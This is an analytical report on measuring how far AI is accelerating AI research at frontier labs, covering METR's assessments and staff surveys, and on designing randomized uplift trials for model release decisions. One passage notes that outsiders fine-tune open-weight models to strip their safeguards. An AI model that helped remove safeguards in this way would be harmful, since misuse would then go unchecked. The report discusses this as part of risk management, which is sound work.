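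Sustaining a faster pace is harder than reaching it, because the easiest improvements come first. Suppose each improvement takes 25% more work than the last. A company that makes one improvement a year can keep that pace by growing its workforce 25% a year. If AI lets it make two a year, the work required grows by 56% a year, while the workforce still grows by only 25%. To keep making two a year, the company needs the speedup from AI to grow by 25% a year as well.

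Better AI might produce that extra speedup. If it produced more than enough, progress would keep accelerating by itself. A paper that Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss in METR's *Notes* (July 2026) models whether such feedback could sustain itself. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers would now need a speedup of about 10x, a figure she raised to allow for diminishing returns. She notes that this is close to the 12x that some staff informally report for the company's internal models. The agreement is only weak support, since it is between a rough model and people's guesses about their own speed.

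### Asking the staff

Anthropic has often used staff surveys in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it asked 18 employees who used Claude Code heavily how much the model raised their productivity. The median answer was 2x and the mean was 3.2x. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, answers from 16 employees ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x and a mean of about 2.5x.

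In a group this small, one enthusiast can visibly raise the mean. If one person out of 16 answers 8x instead of 2x, the mean rises by almost 0.4. Choosing heavy users also makes the result a poor guide to the company as a whole.

The 16 employees in the Opus 4.6 survey were also asked whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and none said it could. Even if they had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with as many as 17% of staff disagreeing.

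In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of such a survey in its February risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automating research. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions evidence that Anthropic had but didn't publish, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

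METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. Based on the risk report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A conclusion can therefore be correct even if the survey cited for it is weak, and the weakness becomes dangerous only when other evidence is no longer available.

Anthropic later reported a higher staff estimate, a gain of about 4x with Claude Mythos, a more capable model that it first gave to selected organizations in April. According to Redwood Research, a literal 4x gain would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having all its technical employees work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely. Under Cotra's assumptions, a true 4x gain would speed up overall progress by about 1.5x, which would not put the company over its threshold.

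Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold growth in its code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

### How much of the research AI does

A company can also measure how much of its research AI carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish this measure, along with how well people oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

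The growth is striking, but the share of work does not directly measure speedup. If people would have done all of the 26% anyway, and it now took them no time, they would finish the old workload in 74% of the time, a 1.35x speedup. The gain would be smaller if supervising Claude took a lot of time, or if much of the 26% was work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

OpenAI reports that, without help, its agents complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegate to them (Udinmwen, 2026, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). It says the agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a finished model). It also says that people remain central to its AI development.

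An average success rate like this depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The agents would succeed 52% of the time on equal numbers of training-run checks and inference tasks, and 74% of the time if there were nine checks for every inference task. The rate will rise if staff learn to delegate only what agents do well, even if the agents don't improve, and it may fall if staff start to delegate harder work because the agents have improved.

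Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speedup in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One Gemini 4 model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. By late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

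Google's October report shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of pace. The report is consistent with Anthropic's claims, because the two companies may be moving at different speeds and each uses its own index.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the most detailed outside evidence about a company's pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the project for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

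METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's models gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x). Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. From all its evidence, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

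The result depends partly on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting acceleration. METR got 1.4x when it included models from all developers, and suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

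Underestimating a past score can make progress appear to accelerate much more than it did. Suppose a company's index rises from 100 to 120 over two years and then to 140 in the third. The annual gain appears to have doubled from 10 points to 20. If the 120 should have been 124, the annual gain rose only from 12 points to 16, or by a third.

An index of benchmark scores also leaves out much of what people want AI to do. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and might not extend to messier work.

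METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The share due to AI matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. Cotra thinks it's enough that the doubling is plausibly due to AI, and concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

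Readers can't check METR's reasoning on this point, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left both its researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the material that METR saw but could not describe.

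Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and improving capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. These arrangements offer some protection, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

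### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's public position changed within three months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two |
| September 22 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI |
| Early November | Amended prospectus for investors | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
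| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though that is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold, based on what it expects |

Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version of its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

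Both descriptions of 1.97x are correct, but they leave very different impressions. A reader of the public report would reasonably have assumed that Anthropic was some distance from its threshold. No available measurement could show that 1.97x was really below 2x, since METR's own interval ran from 1.5x to 2.8x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said that these models might already have crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold.

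In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) argues that the two November documents from Anthropic can both be true because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go. In the prospectus, Anthropic says it based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, since expecting a doubling is enough.

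The announcement is therefore limited evidence of present acceleration. In it, Anthropic, which has access to data that nobody else has, told investors and the public what it expects. This doesn't confirm METR's estimate, and people outside the company can't test the forecast until later models arrive.

### Evidence gathered before Opus 5.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, it had METR examine the model. METR (2026) considered two claims: that using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

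METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and had an exact score. Another used a collection of rated conceptual arguments to test reasoning on questions that require judgment and have no simple answer.

Such tests can show that a model lacks an ability needed for a dramatic acceleration. They are less useful for estimating a moderate one, since a model that fails to find a faster training method by itself may still save a researcher hours by running the experiments. Tests of Opus 5.5 are of little use for assessing the claim about the past, which depends on how Anthropic's staff had worked with earlier models.

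The review was not meant to check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policy. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from able to substitute for its research staff and that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. It described external testing as consistent with these conclusions.

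According to Mowshowitz, the same system card contained an estimate that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast. Six weeks later, after spending far longer with much better access, METR put it at about twice the earlier rate. Both figures have wide margins of error, so the later one doesn't prove the earlier one wrong. But a company deciding on a release in September could rely only on the quick tests and its own internal measures.

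### The part played by randomized trials

None of the companies or evaluators has publicly cited a randomized trial as direct evidence of whether a company had crossed one of these thresholds. METR drew on benchmark trends, internal data and interviews to assess Anthropic, and relied on tests of the model to review Opus 5.5. Anthropic used surveys, internal measures and forecasts to make its own judgments. The material Anthropic redacted could include a trial, but METR doesn't mention one in its descriptions of that material.

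Trials had an indirect influence by giving people a reason to distrust the surveys. METR's criticism of the February risk report argued in part that METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. This probably referred to the 2025 trial, in which developers mistakenly believed that AI had saved them time. A commenter called wunan on the forum LessWrong cited the same trial as a reason not to believe a median staff estimate of 2x.

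The 2025 trial can fairly be used to widen the uncertainty around Anthropic employees' estimates of their speed in 2026. It can't show how much they misjudge it, because they use far better models and do different work. METR's fixed-task pilot was more recent, but it compared two capable models on one script and did not appear until November.

A trial alone could not have settled whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because even an exact measurement of researchers' speed would not show how much computing power limits them. But it could have tested whether AI was responsible for the acceleration in benchmark scores. METR calls developer productivity an important input to the acceleration of AI research. If a trial had found that Anthropic's researchers worked twice as fast with AI, rather than the 12 times as fast that some of them report, Cotra's assumptions would imply that overall progress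 was only 1.2 times as fast as before. Most of the acceleration would then have needed another explanation.

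## Designing a measurement for a release decision

Developers have no standard procedure for running a trial before deciding whether to release a model. The best available guide is the experience of people who have run uplift studies. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025 about 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants. Six of the studies concerned biology. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about trials that developers run internally.

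The interviewees described nine challenges and proposed nine solutions. The table pairs each challenge with one or two solutions, though most solutions apply to several challenges.

| Challenge | Proposed solution |
|---|---|
| Tasks that represent real work | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Choice of control condition | Agreed conventions for common settings |
| Recruiting the right people | Natural experiments, such as phased rollouts |
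| Uneven skill with AI | Measuring skill, training participants |
| Models that change during a study | Access to fixed, labelled versions |
| Contamination of the control group | Monitoring, blocked websites, separated groups |
| Participants' expectations of AI | Statistical analysis afterwards |
| Secrecy about methods | Full details for a restricted audience |
| Results that expire | Shared tasks and fixed model versions |

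The remaining solution is to rehearse the trial with AI agents as participants, which can expose a badly designed task before anyone pays people to attempt it.

### What can spoil the estimate

Five of these challenges matter most for a release decision. The choice of control condition determines what question the trial answers and can reverse the conclusion, as a later example shows.

A model that changes during the study is the only challenge that Paskov and colleagues consider specific to language models. One interviewee noticed that a hosted model had begun refusing requests it used to carry out, and the earlier version was no longer available. An update can bias the comparison if it reaches some participants before others. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison is still fair, but the result mixes the effects of the two versions. For example, if a model saves 20% of people's time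 before an update and 40% after it, a trial split evenly between the two versions will show a saving of about 30%, which is wrong for both.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pinning the model version so that it stays the same for everyone throughout the trial. This is easier with open-weight models, because researchers can keep their own copy. They also need to freeze the agent software around the model, since updating it can matter as much as changing the model.

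Uneven skill with AI can distort a small trial. Suppose eight of 20 participants are heavy users of AI. If the 20 are split at random into two groups of ten, there is a 17% probability that one group gets at least six of the eight. Researchers can prevent this by randomizing heavy and light users separately, so that each group gets four heavy users. They still have to decide which users' skill level matters. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

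Contamination occurs when people in the control group use the AI they are supposed to work without. If AI halves the time a task takes and the control group secretly uses it on a fifth of its tasks, the measured speed multiplier falls from 2x to 1.8x. Interviewees suggested restricted laptops and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Excluding those who confess can bias the comparison, because it removes the people keenest on AI from only one of the groups. Reporting the result both with and without them is safer. Contamination is less of a risk in a trial of an unreleased model, because the control group cannot get the model elsewhere.

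Study results also go out of date. Researchers can rerun a benchmark whenever a new model appears, but they usually have to recruit new people to repeat an uplift study. The Center for Global Development notes that a randomized trial can take two years or longer from planning to final results, by which time the AI model may no longer be available. Users and tools change too. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. A developer should therefore date each estimate and state what would make it out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends new tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release.

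### Five designs

Researchers can choose among at least five designs, which answer different questions. The durations in the table are rough and exclude most of the preparation time.

| Design | Question it answers | Main source of bias | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' own tasks, with and without AI | How much does permission to use AI change the time real work takes? | People withhold tasks or stay away | About $74,000 in pay for METR's 2025 trial | Months |
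| Assignment by person | What happens when people can use AI for everything, or for nothing? | People who rely on AI stay away | High, because it needs many people | Weeks to months |
| Fixed tasks | How much does AI help with these particular tasks? | The tasks may not resemble real work | About $10,000 per model in one proposal, or perhaps $100,000 with experts | Days to weeks |
| Model against model | How much does a new model add to another one? | The tasks may favour the newer model | Moderate, because few people refuse | Days to weeks |
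| Phased rollout | How does access change an organization's ordinary output? | Low take-up, and use of other AI tools | Low, if the rollout would happen anyway | Weeks to months |

One trial can combine several designs. In METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script, for example, researchers set the task, assigned people at random and compared two models.

Letting people work on their own tasks gives the most realistic result, but it now suffers badly from selection, because participants hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI. Randomizing people rather than tasks prevents this. Each person also stays in one condition, so their work with AI can't affect their work without it. Colleagues can still affect each other, however. If a developer with AI produces twice as much code and a colleague without AI has to review it, the colleague slows down, and AI looks more helpful than it is.

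*Principles and Guidelines* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way people influence one another, which here means assigning whole teams. That costs precision, because members of a team resemble each other. The loss depends on the team size, m, and on the correlation between teammates' results, ρ:

effective number of people = actual number ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With teams of five and a correlation of 0.2, a trial of 100 people is only as informative as one with 56 independent people.

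Fixed tasks are the easiest to repeat. A proposal on the forum LessWrong would have engineers attempt about 50 tasks with each important new model, with a new set of tasks every few months. Each task would take about an hour with AI, so the estimated cost of about $10,000 per model works out to $200 an hour. The cost could be ten times as high for experts in a field such as AI research. Having two or three engineers attempt every task, which the proposal suggests may be necessary, would double or triple the $10,000. No engineer should see the same task twice, because the second attempt would be much faster.

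The proposal acknowledges that tasks suitable for such a test are easy to grade and economically valuable, so companies also train their next models to do them. The measured gain will therefore tend to exceed the gain across a researcher's whole job. A test with fixed tasks also can't show how people change their work when they get a better model, so it measures only what METR calls uplift on old tasks.

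Comparing two models avoids asking anyone to give up AI, and an outside event can sometimes replace random assignment. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the US export-control order that cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in June. It compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

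This outcome had little room to improve, since the Fable 5 users were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests before the model came out. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A queue for human review is therefore unlikely to have hidden the model's benefit, but a merge is also weak evidence of useful work. Hua had a good substitute for random assignment but no measure of how long the work took. An outcome such as the time needed to reach a set result would be more informative for a release decision.

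A phased rollout gives people access at different times. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that companies often introduce products in stages anyway, so randomizing the order would add little burden. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) includes this trial design under the name "stepped wedge". Suppose a developer divides 400 employees into four random groups and gives one more group access each week. For three weeks, researchers can compare employees who have the model with those still waiting. The comparison ends in the fourth week, when everyone has access.

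A developer could do this with its own staff before a public release. But most research projects take longer than three weeks, and the staff may differ greatly from outside users. A developer can't phase the release of weights in the same way, because the first recipients can pass them on to everyone else. It would have to phase access to a hosted version.

### How large the trial must be

The 2025 trial had a standard error of about 0.08 on the logarithm of time. An unbiased trial of this size would be precise enough for many release decisions. A doubling of speed changes the logarithm of time by:

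ln(1 ÷ 2) ≈ −0.69

If AI made no difference, 95% of such trials would give an estimated change in task time between −15% and +17%. Those trials would therefore easily rule out a doubling of speed, which is more than eight standard errors from no effect. If AI actually cut time by 20%, a 1.25x speedup, a trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting it.

Halving the standard error to 0.04 would take about four times as many developers and tasks, or 64 developers and 984 tasks. That would cost nearly $300,000 at the 2025 trial's rate of pay. The larger trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an 11% cut in time.

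Adding tasks without adding developers would reduce the error less. Suppose the true effect of AI varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. With 16 developers, the selection of developers alone contributes a standard error of 0.2 ÷ √16, or 0.05, however many tasks each of them does.

The LessWrong proposal would give a rougher estimate. If each of 50 tasks were done once with each of two models, and times varied about as much as in the 2025 trial, the standard error would be about 0.12. An estimate of 1.5x would have an interval from about 1.2x to 1.9x. This is precise enough to detect a large jump between models but not to measure a small one.

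Selection bias is harder to fix than imprecision, because a larger sample would not reduce it. METR's repeat trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, making it more than three times the size of the first. In the earlier example of withheld tasks, the submitted tasks showed a saving of 6% when the true saving could have been 31%. That error is 0.31 on the logarithmic scale, or about four times the first trial's standard error.

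Researchers can limit the damage by asking participants to list all their tasks, including those they don't want to submit, and to estimate how long each would take without AI. Let w be the withheld tasks' share of those hours, and let R be the time with AI divided by the time without it on the submitted tasks. Even if AI finished the withheld tasks instantly, the speed multiplier could not exceed this limit:

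largest possible speed multiplier = 1 ÷ [(1 − w) × R]

If AI saves 6% of the time on submitted tasks and people withhold 30% of their work, the overall speedup is at most 1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.94), or 1.52x, even if AI reduces the time for the withheld work to zero. For the overall speedup to reach 2x, people would have to withhold at least 47% of their work. This limit depends on people's estimates of their hours, ignores chance error and doesn't cover those who refused to join the trial. But it can rule out the most alarming possibilities, which a larger sample of the same kind can't do.

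A precise result may also fail to apply elsewhere. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, which reanalyzes the 2025 trial as one of many possible trials, reports a typical standard deviation between medical trials of about 0.22 on the logarithmic scale. If AI trials vary as much, one large trial with a standard error of 0.04 would estimate the average effect across settings with a standard error of about 0.22. Four trials of the original size, each with different kinds of people and work, would reduce that to about 0.12. For roughly the same money, a developer would learn more about the likely range of users from several small trials in varied settings than from one large trial.

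### Effects that grow after release

A trial measures what people can do with a model at the time. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse this with how well people would perform with the model after a few more years of learning to use AI. Nobody can withdraw public weights, so a developer has to allow for users' later improvement before releasing them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model to add harmful capabilities or remove safeguards, and can easily switch off any protective software that comes with it. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example of how better reasoning can make misuse more practical if users can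 still get around a model's safeguards.

OpenAI tried to anticipate such changes before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company's researchers maximized a model's biological capabilities and tested it before and after. They also asked how much more performance stronger methods could get out of the model, and how easily someone could apply those methods after release.

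A trial of research uplift could compare two groups. One would use the model as the developer plans to release it. The other would use a version fine-tuned for AI research, with the best available agent software, and would consist of people with long experience of such tools. The difference between the groups would indicate how much the uplift might grow, though it would not account for tools not yet invented.

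The control group needs the same software as the treatment group, because better software may improve older models too. Suppose a task takes 15 hours with the best public model and 10 hours with the new one, a multiplier of 1.5x. If new software cuts both times by 30%, the multiplier stays at 1.5x. But if the older model can't make much use of the software, the times might fall to 14 hours and 6 hours, and the multiplier would rise to 2.3x.

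The likely users also differ from the developer's own staff. They include outside AI laboratories with less computing power, which limits how much AI assistance can speed up their research. In an earlier example, four days of human work came before a six-day experiment, and making the human work ten times faster sped up the whole cycle by 1.56x. A laboratory with half the computing power might need twelve days for the same experiment. The same tenfold speedup in human work would then shorten its cycle from 16 days to 12.4, a speedup of 1.29x.

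But such a laboratory might gain more in other respects, because it may lack specialists whose knowledge the model can partly replace, and it can build on the released weights without paying to train a comparable model. A trial among the developer's employees could therefore overestimate or underestimate the laboratory's gain. Recruiting outside researchers and giving them a realistic limit on computing power would produce a more relevant estimate.

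### The best model already public

Developers of open-weight models often consider a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* compares gpt-oss with open and closed models available at the time. The paper explains that OpenAI treated this comparison as more important than in earlier releases because it could do little after publishing the weights. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing ones.

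The choice of comparison can change the release decision. In a made-up example, a developer will release a model only if it speeds up a research task by less than 2x. People need ten hours to do the task with the new model.

| Control condition | Hours needed | New model's speed multiplier | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 4x | No |
| Open-weight model from a year ago | 24 | 2.4x | No |
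| Best open-weight model today | 15 | 1.5x | Yes |
| Best hosted model today | 9 | 0.9x | Yes |

The best open-weight model already available is the fairest comparison for this decision. People can keep using it whatever the developer decides, so the trial measures what publication would add. Comparing the new model with no AI would count abilities that people already have as effects of publication. Comparing it with a hosted model would understate what publication adds, because the hosted model's owner can monitor users, refuse them or withdraw the model. The developer should also ignore a rival's model that is due soon but not yet public, because otherwise two developers could each justify a release by pointing to the other's plans.

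*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which were already public, performed comparably, so on that test gpt-oss-120b added little to what anyone could already download.

Small speedups from successive releases can add up to a large one. If each of three releases makes people 1.5x as fast as the one before, each stays under a 2x limit, but together they make people about 3.4x as fast. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish the control condition within a study from a baseline, which is a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. A developer could use the best public model as the control and a stored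 copy of an older open-weight model as a fixed baseline. People would probably be more willing to work with the old model than without AI.

*Principles and Guidelines* points out that many capability thresholds in policies refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether the people in the baseline already have AI. Two evaluators could therefore run equally good trials with different baselines and reach opposite conclusions about the same threshold.

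### Whether trials should decide releases

The main argument for requiring a trial is that a release decision depends on the effect of the model itself. A company whose research sped up after it adopted a model may also have hired better people or bought more computing power, which is why *Principles and Guidelines* argues that deployment decisions need causal evidence. Staff estimates are a poor substitute for a trial, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

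A developer who uses a trial to decide a release has to choose in advance what result would count as safe. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. This makes sense for a researcher announcing a discovery, but it could be dangerous if a developer released every model that had not been shown to give significant uplift. Under that rule, the smallest and least precise trials would be the easiest to pass. The 2025 trial's result, with a p-value of about 0.03, would not have met the 0.005 threshold.

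Requiring the whole interval to lie below the limit would be safer. Suppose the limit is 2x and the standard error is 0.08. An estimate of 1.5x has an interval from about 1.3x to 1.8x, so the model passes. An estimate of 1.8x has an interval from about 1.5x to 2.1x, so the model fails even though the estimate is below the limit. This rule gives developers a reason to run larger trials. For an open-weight model, developers would also need to leave a margin for later improvement.

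The most common objection is that trials are too slow. In his post for METR, Righetti is sympathetic to the view that running a trial for every model is infeasible. METR, for example, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for only ten business days before its release.

A short trial could fit into that time if its organizers had already prepared the task and recruited the participants. With two groups of 40 people, each person working one eight-hour day, the trial would need eight participants a day for ten business days. At $150 an hour, pay would come to $96,000. If people's speeds vary as much as in the earlier example of a fixed-task trial, the model would count as under a 2x limit only if the trial's estimate was about 1.6x or lower. Righetti also suggests that, when decisions require constant evidence, a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as new models appear. The organizers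 would then not have to start again for each model.

Other thorough methods are also slow. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, longer than the eight-week laboratory trial of novices, though setting up that trial took much more time. Slowness is also a weaker objection when the weights will be public, because the release is permanent and a delay of a few weeks is not. The drawbacks of waiting are that users go without the model and a rival may publish an equally capable one in the meantime.

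Trials can also miss what AI does without people. Suppose a research task takes 40 hours by hand, and an agent can complete it after 15 minutes of human instruction. The speed multiplier for human time is 160x, but it doesn't measure how many such tasks the user has enough computing power to run, or whether an agent could choose the next task itself. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. As agents take over more of the work, a trial that counts only hours of human labour will cover less of the risk.

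A trial would be more useful if it included a condition in which the model works alone. If the model does as well alone as with a skilled researcher, evaluators should concentrate on how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. This condition would need no additional participants, so even a short trial could include it.

Researchers also disagree about whether a single study should ever settle a release decision. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs, because a weak study can create false confidence or lead to needless restrictions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* notes that regulators and designers don't currently need a "go/no-go" answer from such studies, and recommends describing in detail how people use the system. But publishing weights is a yes-or-no decision, so someone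 still has to judge whether the detailed evidence supports release.

A trial is most useful as a veto on release. A high estimate of the productivity gain would be a good reason to withhold the weights even if other tests looked reassuring, but a low estimate should not be enough to justify publishing them, because the trial may have missed what the model can do autonomously or after later improvements.

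A developer could also offer the model on its own servers before releasing the weights, and run the trial with outside researchers while it can still withdraw access. It would gain months of evidence about how people learn to use the model, and could then compare the model with the best open-weight model available. A trial of the hosted version would not capture everything people could do with the weights, so the developer would also have to fine-tune the model and include the modified version in the trial.
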